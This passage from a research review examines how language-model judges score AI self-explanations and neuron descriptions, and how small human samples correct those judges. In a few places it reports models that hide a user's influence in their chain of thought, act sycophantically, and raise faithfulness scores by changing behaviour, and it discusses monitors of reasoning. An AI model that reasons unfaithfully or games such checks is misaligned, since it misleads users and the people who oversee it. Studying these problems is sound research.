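Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath reach a more negative conclusion in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, using another test that needs no human reader. They give a model its own explanation, ask it to write other inputs that could have the same explanation, and check whether its answers to those inputs match the original one. The answers changed too much for the explanations to count as sufficient, and more capable models did no better. The two results are compatible, because an explanation that removes a third of a judge's errors is informative but far from enough to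 determine what the model will do.

#### Does the choice of judge matter?

Five judges made each prediction: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Mayne and colleagues measured how closely the judges' rankings of the 18 target models agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.75, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between two judges. Explanations from every target model improved all five judges' predictions, except that GPT-5 mini did worse with those from Qwen 3 0.6B. Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour explanations from its own family, while Gemini 3 Flash seemed to do relatively poorly with those from its own.

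When the researchers averaged over four judges at a time, W between the resulting rankings rose to 0.95. Some of that agreement is expected, because any two groups of four out of five judges share three members. Still, the finding that explanations help on average doesn't depend on any one judge. The exact ranking is less certain, and a sixth judge might behave differently. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, three judges gained slightly from explanations and agreed on about 85% of their predictions, but a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse pattern.

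None of this says anything about people, since all five judges are language models.

#### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible text about heart disease might help a judge, whatever the target model's real reasons were. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one that a model from another family had written for its own, identical answer. They also left out judges related to the model that wrote the explanation. NSG came out as follows:

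| Target models | With their own explanations | With another model's explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, judges predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from those of other models, and all the differences are statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a mixture of salary, position, age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five judges predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's.

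The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning that the explanation contains something an outsider who saw only the questions and answers couldn't know. But the borrowed explanations delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though they explained other models' decisions. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require self-knowledge. It could come from reasons that capable models share, in which case the self-explanations may still be faithful, or from general information that would help with any model.

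The remaining few points don't have to come from introspection either. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in a blog post about the paper that models may have learned facts about themselves during training.

### From a score to a training signal

If a judge's predictions can score an explanation, they can also reward one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in five steps:

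1. They create pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the counterfactual is the same question without it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question.
2. The target model answers both questions, with a chain of thought.
3. A model judge reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual. If it is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. The judge also predicts without the chain of thought, to show whether the chain helped or misled it.
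4. An untrained copy of the target model rewrites the chains of thought that failed, with up to ten attempts, until the judge predicts correctly. For cues, the instructions are to state the cue's influence outright.
5. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The loss that training minimizes for each example is

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

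where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the successful and failed chains of thought for question $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that go with them. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.4, so failures count for less, and $\epsilon$ only prevents numerical problems. The weight $R$ is 5 when the chain of thought made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction.

For cues, the researchers score the judge by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it flags and the share of other answers it leaves unflagged. A judge that never flags a cue scores zero, even if it is right most of the time. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets. Prompting a model to be faithful helped far less. The score also improved on cues that had not appeared in training.

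In one example, a user asks a question from an online forum, whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its reasoning but justified answering no on moral grounds, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model was just as sycophantic, but a reader could see it. The model reasoned that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to align with the user's view, and answered no.

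The gain for generic counterfactuals was much smaller, at about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the judge improved even without seeing the chain of thought, because the target model's answers had become more predictable. So a model trained this way can raise its score by changing its behaviour instead of its explanations. Hase and Potts suspect that the gains are small because a model can't predict which features of a question it will need to explain.

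Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, raising Qwen3-235B's score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The gains did not transfer between planted cues and generic questions. Karvonen and colleagues got better transfer by training models on the measured effects of edits to ordinary prompts, which also improved the models' predictions about planted hints. But those models learned to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the results were mixed when the researchers trained models to write explanations.

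### Explanations that only models can use

A model trained to inform another model may learn to write explanations that people misunderstand. Hase and colleagues raised this worry in 2020, when they trained a target model and a T5 judge together so that the explanations would help the judge. They had already found that people were better at predicting human answers and models were better at predicting other models' answers, by about 13 points on average.

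The evidence for such drift comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). In the paper's game, a speaker model describes one of two pictures and a listener tries to identify it. When the speaker and a model listener learned together from scratch, the model listener was right on 98% of hard pairs, while human listeners were right on 50%, which is chance.

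That speaker had invented its own code, so the result isn't surprising. A second experiment is more relevant because the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. As the researchers let more parts of the two models learn together, the model listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. The speaker once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the model listener had learned to give the caption a more specific meaning. So a model and a person can interpret the same caption differently, even when it is fluent and accurate.

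This doesn't apply directly to Hase and Potts, whose judge stays fixed during training and so can't develop a private code with the target model. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a fixed listener, and people understood three of the four speakers better as a result. But the fixed listener was still 1 to 12 points more accurate than people, so a model's score would have overstated how well people understood.

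The chains of thought that Hase and Potts print are mostly readable, and the one about the doughnut is easy to understand. Another, about whether it makes sense to stop taking a boy camping because he can swim, is less clear. After training, the model wrote that "lacking that skill would not be a prerequisite for attending". This helped the judge predict the answer for a boy who can't swim, but the sentence is garbled, and a person might wonder why it is there. One example proves little, and the researchers didn't test human readers.

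One reply to the objection is that predictive information is valuable whoever extracts it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also trains models to explain themselves consistently, counts an explanation as useful if it helps an external simulator, whether "a user or a piece of code". In its example, a model explains that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but an accurate statement of it lets an automated auditor find the requests that the model will wrongly refuse or accept.

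This reply is convincing when the reader is a model. Companies already use language models to monitor chains of thought, and explanations that improve a monitor's predictions make it a better monitor, even if no person could follow them. But the reply doesn't justify giving the same explanations to people or treating a model's gain as an estimate of theirs, especially since model judges gained far more than people when Hong and Roth tested both. If people have to check the monitor's work, they need to understand the explanations too.

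### What each metric can claim

| Metric | Predicting what people would understand | Detecting unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | Weak agreement with three expert readers | Only on average |
| *ALMANACS* | Same overall result as ten people, but different results on some topics | Can show that a method adds nothing, not that it is faithful |
| NSG | Not tested | On average, with borrowed explanations as a control |
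| Counterfactual simulation training | Not tested | Good for planted cues, weak for generic questions |

None of these metrics has been validated as a substitute for human readers, though some researchers use such scores that way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses an automated judge's simulatability scores to approximate how useful explanations are to people, on the grounds that simulatability correlates with human evaluations. The item-by-item comparison in 2020 supports this only modestly, and the crowdworkers' ratings do not support it.

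The metrics are more plausible as measures of faithfulness, but prediction is an imperfect test of it. If explanations don't improve a capable judge's predictions when there is room for improvement, they are probably unfaithful or incomplete. An improvement is weaker evidence, because explanations borrowed from other models produced most of the same gain. NSG is also an average over many explanations, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, so a user can't tell from a model's good score whether to believe a particular explanation. Planted cues come closest to testing single explanations, because removing a cue shows whether it changed the answer.

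## Scoring descriptions of neurons, features and concepts

Interpretability tools often describe a target model's internal parts instead of its answers. Researchers can measure what these parts do, which makes the descriptions easier to check than most self-explanations. For each token the model reads, every neuron has an activation, a number that shows how strongly the neuron responds. If a tool describes a neuron as "active on names of cities", anyone with access to the model can test the description by running sentences about cities through it and checking the neuron's activations.

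### Predicting activations from a description

Writing such descriptions by hand is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore automated both the writing and the checking. Their procedure, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, along with the activation for each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
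2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees only the description and some passages, and predicts the activation for each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is the real activation for token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulator's prediction, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Here is an invented example with five tokens and three possible descriptions of the same neuron:

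| | She | flew | to | Paris | yesterday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "words about travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Predicted from "verbs of movement" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |

For "names of cities", both averages are 2. The top of the fraction is 70 and the two sums of squares are 62 and 80, so the score is 70 / √(62 × 80), or 0.99.

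GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but those for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

Bills and colleagues also found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human ones and that its simulations were not yet as good as people's. People preferred the descriptions with higher scores, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. This is evidence against the worry that a description might help GPT-4 make predictions in a way that people can't follow. But someone can prefer one description to another without understanding either well enough to predict activations from it.

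The researchers then adjusted weighted combinations of neurons to raise the scores of GPT-4's descriptions. In one layer, the average score rose from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for these combinations. The combinations may be more natural units than neurons, but the score alone can't establish that, because the method selects for combinations that GPT-4 can describe well.

### Fluent descriptions and real activations

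In this procedure the model judge makes predictions from the description, and these are checked against the measured activations. The judge never gives an opinion of the description itself. If it relies on a fluent description of the wrong pattern, its predictions will be wrong and the score will fall. "Verbs of movement" scores −0.14 in the example above, and better writing wouldn't raise that score.

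If a researcher asks a model judge to rate a description's quality from 1 to 5 without showing it any activations, the judge has only the text to assess, so a convincing description gets a high rating whether or not it is true. Cai and colleagues found that explanations led most of the judges they tested to accept more wrong answers in this situation.

Real activations protect against persuasive but wrong descriptions only on the passages that a researcher tests. In the example, "names of cities" would score 0.99 even if Paris were the only city the neuron responded to, because the sentence contains no other city. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed that this is a serious problem in practice.

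The researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to those words. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the description. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fit its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

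This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had said only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Still, a developer who read "days of the week" would reasonably expect the neuron to respond to Thursday.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, the chance of finding at least one is

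$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one passage in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the error would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

A description can also be right about when a neuron is active but wrong about what it does. To test this, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 there too. On most tasks, swaps worked about as often with neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions as with randomly chosen neurons, except for neurons related to numbers. Choosing neurons by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words worked far better, so the failure wasn't just due to the difficulty of the task.

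Even a high score on well-chosen passages wouldn't show that a person would understand the description. Over 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". This might mean words that begin with those two letters, or it might include words with other negative prefixes, such as "un". A simulator's predictions are based on one reading, and if that happens to be the right one, the score will be high, even though a person may choose the other. A high quality rating doesn't show that a person would understand the description either, only that the model judge rated the wording well.

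### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, and sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the numbers with yes/no questions. In detection, the judge reads a description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature.

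The description of one of their features mentions words for returning or reversing. In detection, a judge should accept a passage containing "want to quickly circle back" and reject one about frozen pizzas. In fuzzing, it should accept the first passage only if the marked words are the ones about going back. A description that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the researchers recommend using both.

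They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of what activates the feature. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and these ratings, and the cost with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
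| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

The tests that use less compute tracked people's ratings at least as well as simulation did. With only 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead could be due to chance. People also had an easier task than the model judge, because they rated how well a description fitted a passage and didn't have to predict anything. The correlations are evidence that high-scoring descriptions look right to people, but not that people could use them.

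van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable these scores are when researchers change parts of the procedure that shouldn't matter. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

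A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and values near 0 mean that the differences between features are mostly noise. The results for features from two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, were:

| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| Different model writes the description | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
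| New random sample of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on a description's wording, as one would hope for scores tied to real activations. Fuzzing scores did depend on wording, even though they had the highest correlation with human ratings in 2024. Fuzzing may therefore be less resistant to fluent text than expected from its design, although the researchers changed only the wording and didn't try to make descriptions more persuasive.

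The result in the bottom row is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether a particular feature has a good description. When new examples were sampled from the same collection of texts, the ten highest-scoring features on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as a random selection would. Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But comparisons of averages are also unreliable, because the choice of sparse autoencoder accounted for less of the variation than these procedural choices did.

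These results mean that a researcher who repeats the scoring with other examples may get a very different score for the same feature. They don't contradict the correlations with human ratings, because in 2024 the people and the model judge assessed the same descriptions.

### Testing features without descriptions

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear pattern, that the description is bad, or that the judge used it poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the description from the test. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and must pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

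This comparison between people and models is one of the most direct in this area, because both did the same task. The two authors served as the human readers. On 56 features, human accuracy averaged 65% and correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 0.84 across features. On a set of 40 features, the two readers correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude correlated with one at 0.86 and the other at 0.69. Each person saw only three to five tests per feature in that set, so these figures are rough.

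People usually found features somewhat easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose find this encouraging because it suggests that the model wasn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see. Weaker judges were less useful. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with people was 0.64.

The two readers were experts in this kind of feature, and a layperson might find fewer patterns. The task also can't test descriptions, because it doesn't include any. A person may see what four passages have in common and still find the written description of it confusing or wrong. In the same study, human accuracy on the task correlated at 0.69 with the feature's fuzzing score and only 0.50 with its detection score. So how easily people see a feature's pattern only moderately predicts how well a model can use the feature's description.

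### People as readers of the descriptions

The most relevant human test asks people to make predictions from a description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to describe features and tests its descriptions this way. Annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activates the feature and one that doesn't activate it, and choose the one they think activates it. They chose correctly more often with this model's descriptions than with the other descriptions tested. Vague descriptions don't help much because the texts are similar, and neither do fluent but false ones, because measured activations determine the right answer.

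Most human evaluations are less demanding. In vision research, people typically look at the images that activate a neuron most and rate how well a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, point out that these raters don't see weaker activations or images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. If a neuron responds only to poodles, its top images will all be poodles, and people will agree that "dogs" describes them. This is the mistake GPT-4 made with "year 2000 and 2001", because the raters too would see only examples that fit the description.

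Oikarinen and colleagues instead ask people whether the described concept appears in each image, then correlate their answers with the neuron's activations across the full range of images. This is the score that Bills and colleagues used, with people in place of the simulator. Getting accurate labels is hard because crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 20 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a worker with that error rate will correctly mark about 17 of them but also mark about 1,300 images without one. Having three people label every image would also cost about $600 per description. By choosing the most informative images and combining ratings statistically, the researchers cut the cost of their full comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

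Weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", scored highest in that comparison, above the more fluent descriptions that language models wrote. If people or models had rated only the quality of the writing, they might well have ranked the fluent descriptions higher.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard measures of how interpretable a vision model's features are don't correlate with one another or with an automated description score. A user study supported the description score as a measure of perceived quality, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), the language model Qwen3-14B stands in for human decision-makers, deciding whether a target model is toxic with or without descriptions of the active features. These decisions have right answers, so a description can't succeed just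 by sounding good, but the result is only a prediction of how people would decide.

### Concepts that explain a classifier

A description of one feature doesn't show how the target model uses it to reach an answer. *ConSim* tests whole explanations of classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. Each explanation lists concepts found in the classifier's internal activity and how much each one matters for each category. A model judge reads a description of the task and the important concepts and, in most versions, example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. The judge gets no explanations of these new texts, because they might give away the answer.

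The researchers ran 24,560 variations with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, for about $7. The best way to find concepts was non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks the classifier's activity into parts that add together without canceling out. Two other common methods did worse than giving the judge no explanation. On a smaller set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced nearly the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini. But a control that showed the classifier's raw internal units, without extracting concepts, came second or third with all three judges, so much of the complexity of concept extraction added little.

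Explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers hid the category names. When the names were visible, GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts without using the concepts. People who know what a surgeon is might do the same. But when the names are hidden, an explanation may help only because it reveals them.

*ConSim* has no human participants, and the researchers acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

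### Agents that run their own experiments

More recent systems use agents, which are language models that can use tools and plan their own steps. An agent can design experiments on a network and revise its description based on the results, rather than only describing examples it is given. An early example is MAIA, which examines neurons in vision models by generating and editing images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA's developers had GPT-4 write image prompts from each description and then choose the prompts most and least likely to activate the neuron. The score again depended on how strongly the neuron responded to the resulting images. On artificial neurons whose function was known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older automatic method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

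In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. One such task is working out who received a drink in a sentence about Mary and John. The agent ran several rounds of experiments on each component and wrote a description of it. GPT-5 then matched this description to one that human experts had published for that circuit. The agent seemed competitive with the experts on six tasks, but did no better than Claude working in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

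These matches were weak evidence that the agent had understood the circuits. One task had only two human descriptions to choose from, so guessing at random would produce a match half the time. Claude seems to have memorised the published findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues. The experts' descriptions also weren't always right. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A judge that compares the agent's description with the experts' may therefore penalise the agent when its description is more accurate.

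A weakness of this method is that GPT-5 compares one text with another without checking either against the target model. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need human descriptions. If an agent claims that several components have the same function, exchanging them should have little effect on the target model's behaviour.

Agents can also design interpretability tools, with a model judge deciding which designs to keep. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program that fits a simple statistical model to data and prints it as text. GPT-4o reads the printout and answers questions about the statistical model. For instance, given the equation y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01, it must calculate the prediction when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. The agent tries to improve both the statistical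 model's predictions on real data and the share of questions GPT-4o gets right.

To check that the agent hadn't tailored the printouts to these questions, Singh and colleagues held back 157 of their 200 tests. One of the new designs passed 71% of the held-back tests while predicting nearly as well as the most accurate existing method, which passed 17%. The new tools also improved the work of four data-analysis agents by 8% to 73%, as rated by GPT-4o against analyses by human experts.

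Singh and colleagues replaced human experiments with these tests because they want tools that agents can read. GPT-4o is a sensible judge for that purpose, and fluent text can't change the right answers to the calculations. But a model can work through a long printed formula that most people would give up on, so a design that scores best on these tests may be worse for human readers than the one it replaced.

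## When a small human sample can correct a model judge

Researchers who want explanations that work for people need human readers, but those readers may not need to read everything. Two statistical methods use a small human sample. The alternative annotator test checks whether a model judge can replace human raters. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's answers with the human ones, which it uses to correct the judge's average.

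### Testing whether a judge can take over

People disagree with one another, so no judge could agree with all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual raters, and count how often it matches the rest of the group at least as well as a person does. The test needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items. Suppose the people have rated explanations as clear or unclear, and one of them is called Ann:

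1. Set Ann's ratings aside. For each explanation, work out how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge, and how many agree with Ann.
2. Compute the share of explanations on which the judge matches the others at least as well as Ann does, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which Ann matches them at least as well as the judge does, $\rho_{\text{Ann}}$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{Ann}} - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ gives the judge some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers and 0.2 when they are experts.
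4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The size of the margin can decide whether the judge wins. In an invented example with 100 explanations, Ann and the judge tie on 65, Ann does better on 20 and the judge does better on 15. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.80 and Ann's is 0.85. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share only has to be significantly higher than 0.65, which it is, so the judge wins even though Ann did slightly better. With a margin of 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, and the judge doesn't win because 0.80 isn't significantly higher.

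Whether a judge passes also depends on how much people agree with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time when labelling how two words are related, but it passed because the crowdworkers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. It failed at comparing chatbot conversations, even though it matched the majority of the experts 68% of the time. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of the ten datasets, none of which is about explanations of AI systems. But results varied between questions about the same material. For pictures of skin lesions, every model passed on colour but had trouble with shape. A researcher who wants ratings of clarity, usefulness and trust should therefore run the test on each one separately.

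The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, swaps one of them for the judge's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so if people's agreement is 0.50, the mixed group's may fall to 0.45. Of 201 judge-dataset pairs, 71 (35%) passed. With each judge's best of five prompts, 95 (47%) passed, but choosing the best prompt gives a judge extra chances to pass by luck, so 35% is the safer figure.

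Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people agree too little for a judge to preserve their agreement. Some explanation tasks come close to this limit. On one of the two tasks Chen and colleagues used in 2023, the kappa between two people was 0.265.

A judge that passes the test can stand in for a typical human rater, but it may share that rater's mistakes, so passing is not evidence that it can detect unfaithful explanations. The test also pools all the items, so a judge could pass while overrating one kind of explanation.

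### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails the test can still be useful, because researchers can measure its average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this for any machine-learning system whose predictions are cheap but unreliable. The version for averages is an old idea from survey sampling. The judge assesses a large number of items, people assess a small number that the judge also assesses, and the estimate is

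$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k - j_k)$$

The first term is the judge's average over the $N$ items that have no human result. The second is the average difference between the human result $h_k$ and the judge's result $j_k$ on the $n$ shared items.

Here is an invented example. A researcher wants to know how much a tool's explanations improve people's predictions of a target model, and measures simulation gain like this:

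| | 2,000 explanations read by the judge only | 100 explanations read by people and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average gain | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| People's average gain | Unknown | 0.03 |

On the shared explanations, people gained 0.13 less than the judge. The corrected estimate is 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02, so a tool that seemed to improve predictions by 15 points probably improves people's predictions very little.

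People's average gain was 0.03 before any correction, so the 2,000 extra readings changed the estimate by only 0.01. The judge did slightly better on the shared explanations than on the rest, which suggests that the 100 were a little easier to use than average, and the formula adjusts for this. The human answers determine the level of the estimate, and the judge only helps to correct for chance differences in which explanations people read.

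The correction is valid however bad the model judge is, but the items judged by both people and the model have to be a random sample from the same population as the items judged only by the model. If people read only the short explanations, their answers can't correct the judge's average on the long ones. The method also corrects only averages and similar summaries, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to trust a particular explanation.

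Researchers have since adapted the method to language models. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it to studies with simulated participants, using human participants as the gold standard. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for a judge's yes/no verdicts, whatever the sizes of the two samples. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive versions for randomised experiments that can weight the model's predictions differently in each condition. This would suit studies of explanations, because a model judge may match people's judgments fairly well when no explanation is shown and much less well when one is.

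### What weak agreement costs

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use. The 95% interval around the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-j}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{h-j}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the human and judged results, and $\sigma_j$ is that of the judged results. With many judged items the second term is tiny, so the width depends mostly on how closely the judge tracks people from one item to the next.

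Suppose that in the example above, gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 across explanations, for both people and the judge, and that people's gains correlate with the judge's at 0.2. That correlation is realistic for a weak judge. Hong and Roth found roughly 60% agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 if people and the judge are each right half the time. The correlation between gains could be even lower, because each gain combines the noise in two predictions.

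The corrected estimate is then 0.02 ± 0.13. The 100 human results alone give 0.03 ± 0.10, so adding 2,000 judged explanations made the result less precise. Subtracting the judge's results on the shared items removed the judge's bias but also added its noise to the estimate.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda(J - \bar j)$$

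Here $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ are the human and judged averages on the shared items, and $J$ is the judge's average on the others. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. If the supply of judged items is unlimited, $J$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_j + \lambda^2\sigma_j^2}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judged results. This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_j$. Substituting that weight gives

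$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

The variance with people alone is $\sigma_h^2/n$, so the judge reduces it by a share equal to the squared correlation. In terms of sample size, $n$ human results become worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$:

| Correlation between people and judge | What 100 human results are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.84 | 340 |
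| 0.9 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of judged explanations is worth about four more human results. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.84 between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both looked for the pattern in a feature's activating passages. If that correlation held up in a larger sample, a model judge could save most of the human work of estimating how easily people see such patterns. Whether a judge is worth adding therefore depends on the task, and a researcher can find out from the shared items.

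Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no other unbiased method does better for yes/no scores, as long as the items are sampled at random and the judge is treated as a black box. They studied AI models grading other AI models. When the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, the squared correlation can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective sample size of the human labels. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the gain was larger than this only when leading models graded a much weaker one. According to a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), the few existing demonstrations with human participants increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, partly because human behaviour is so noisy that no model could predict it well.

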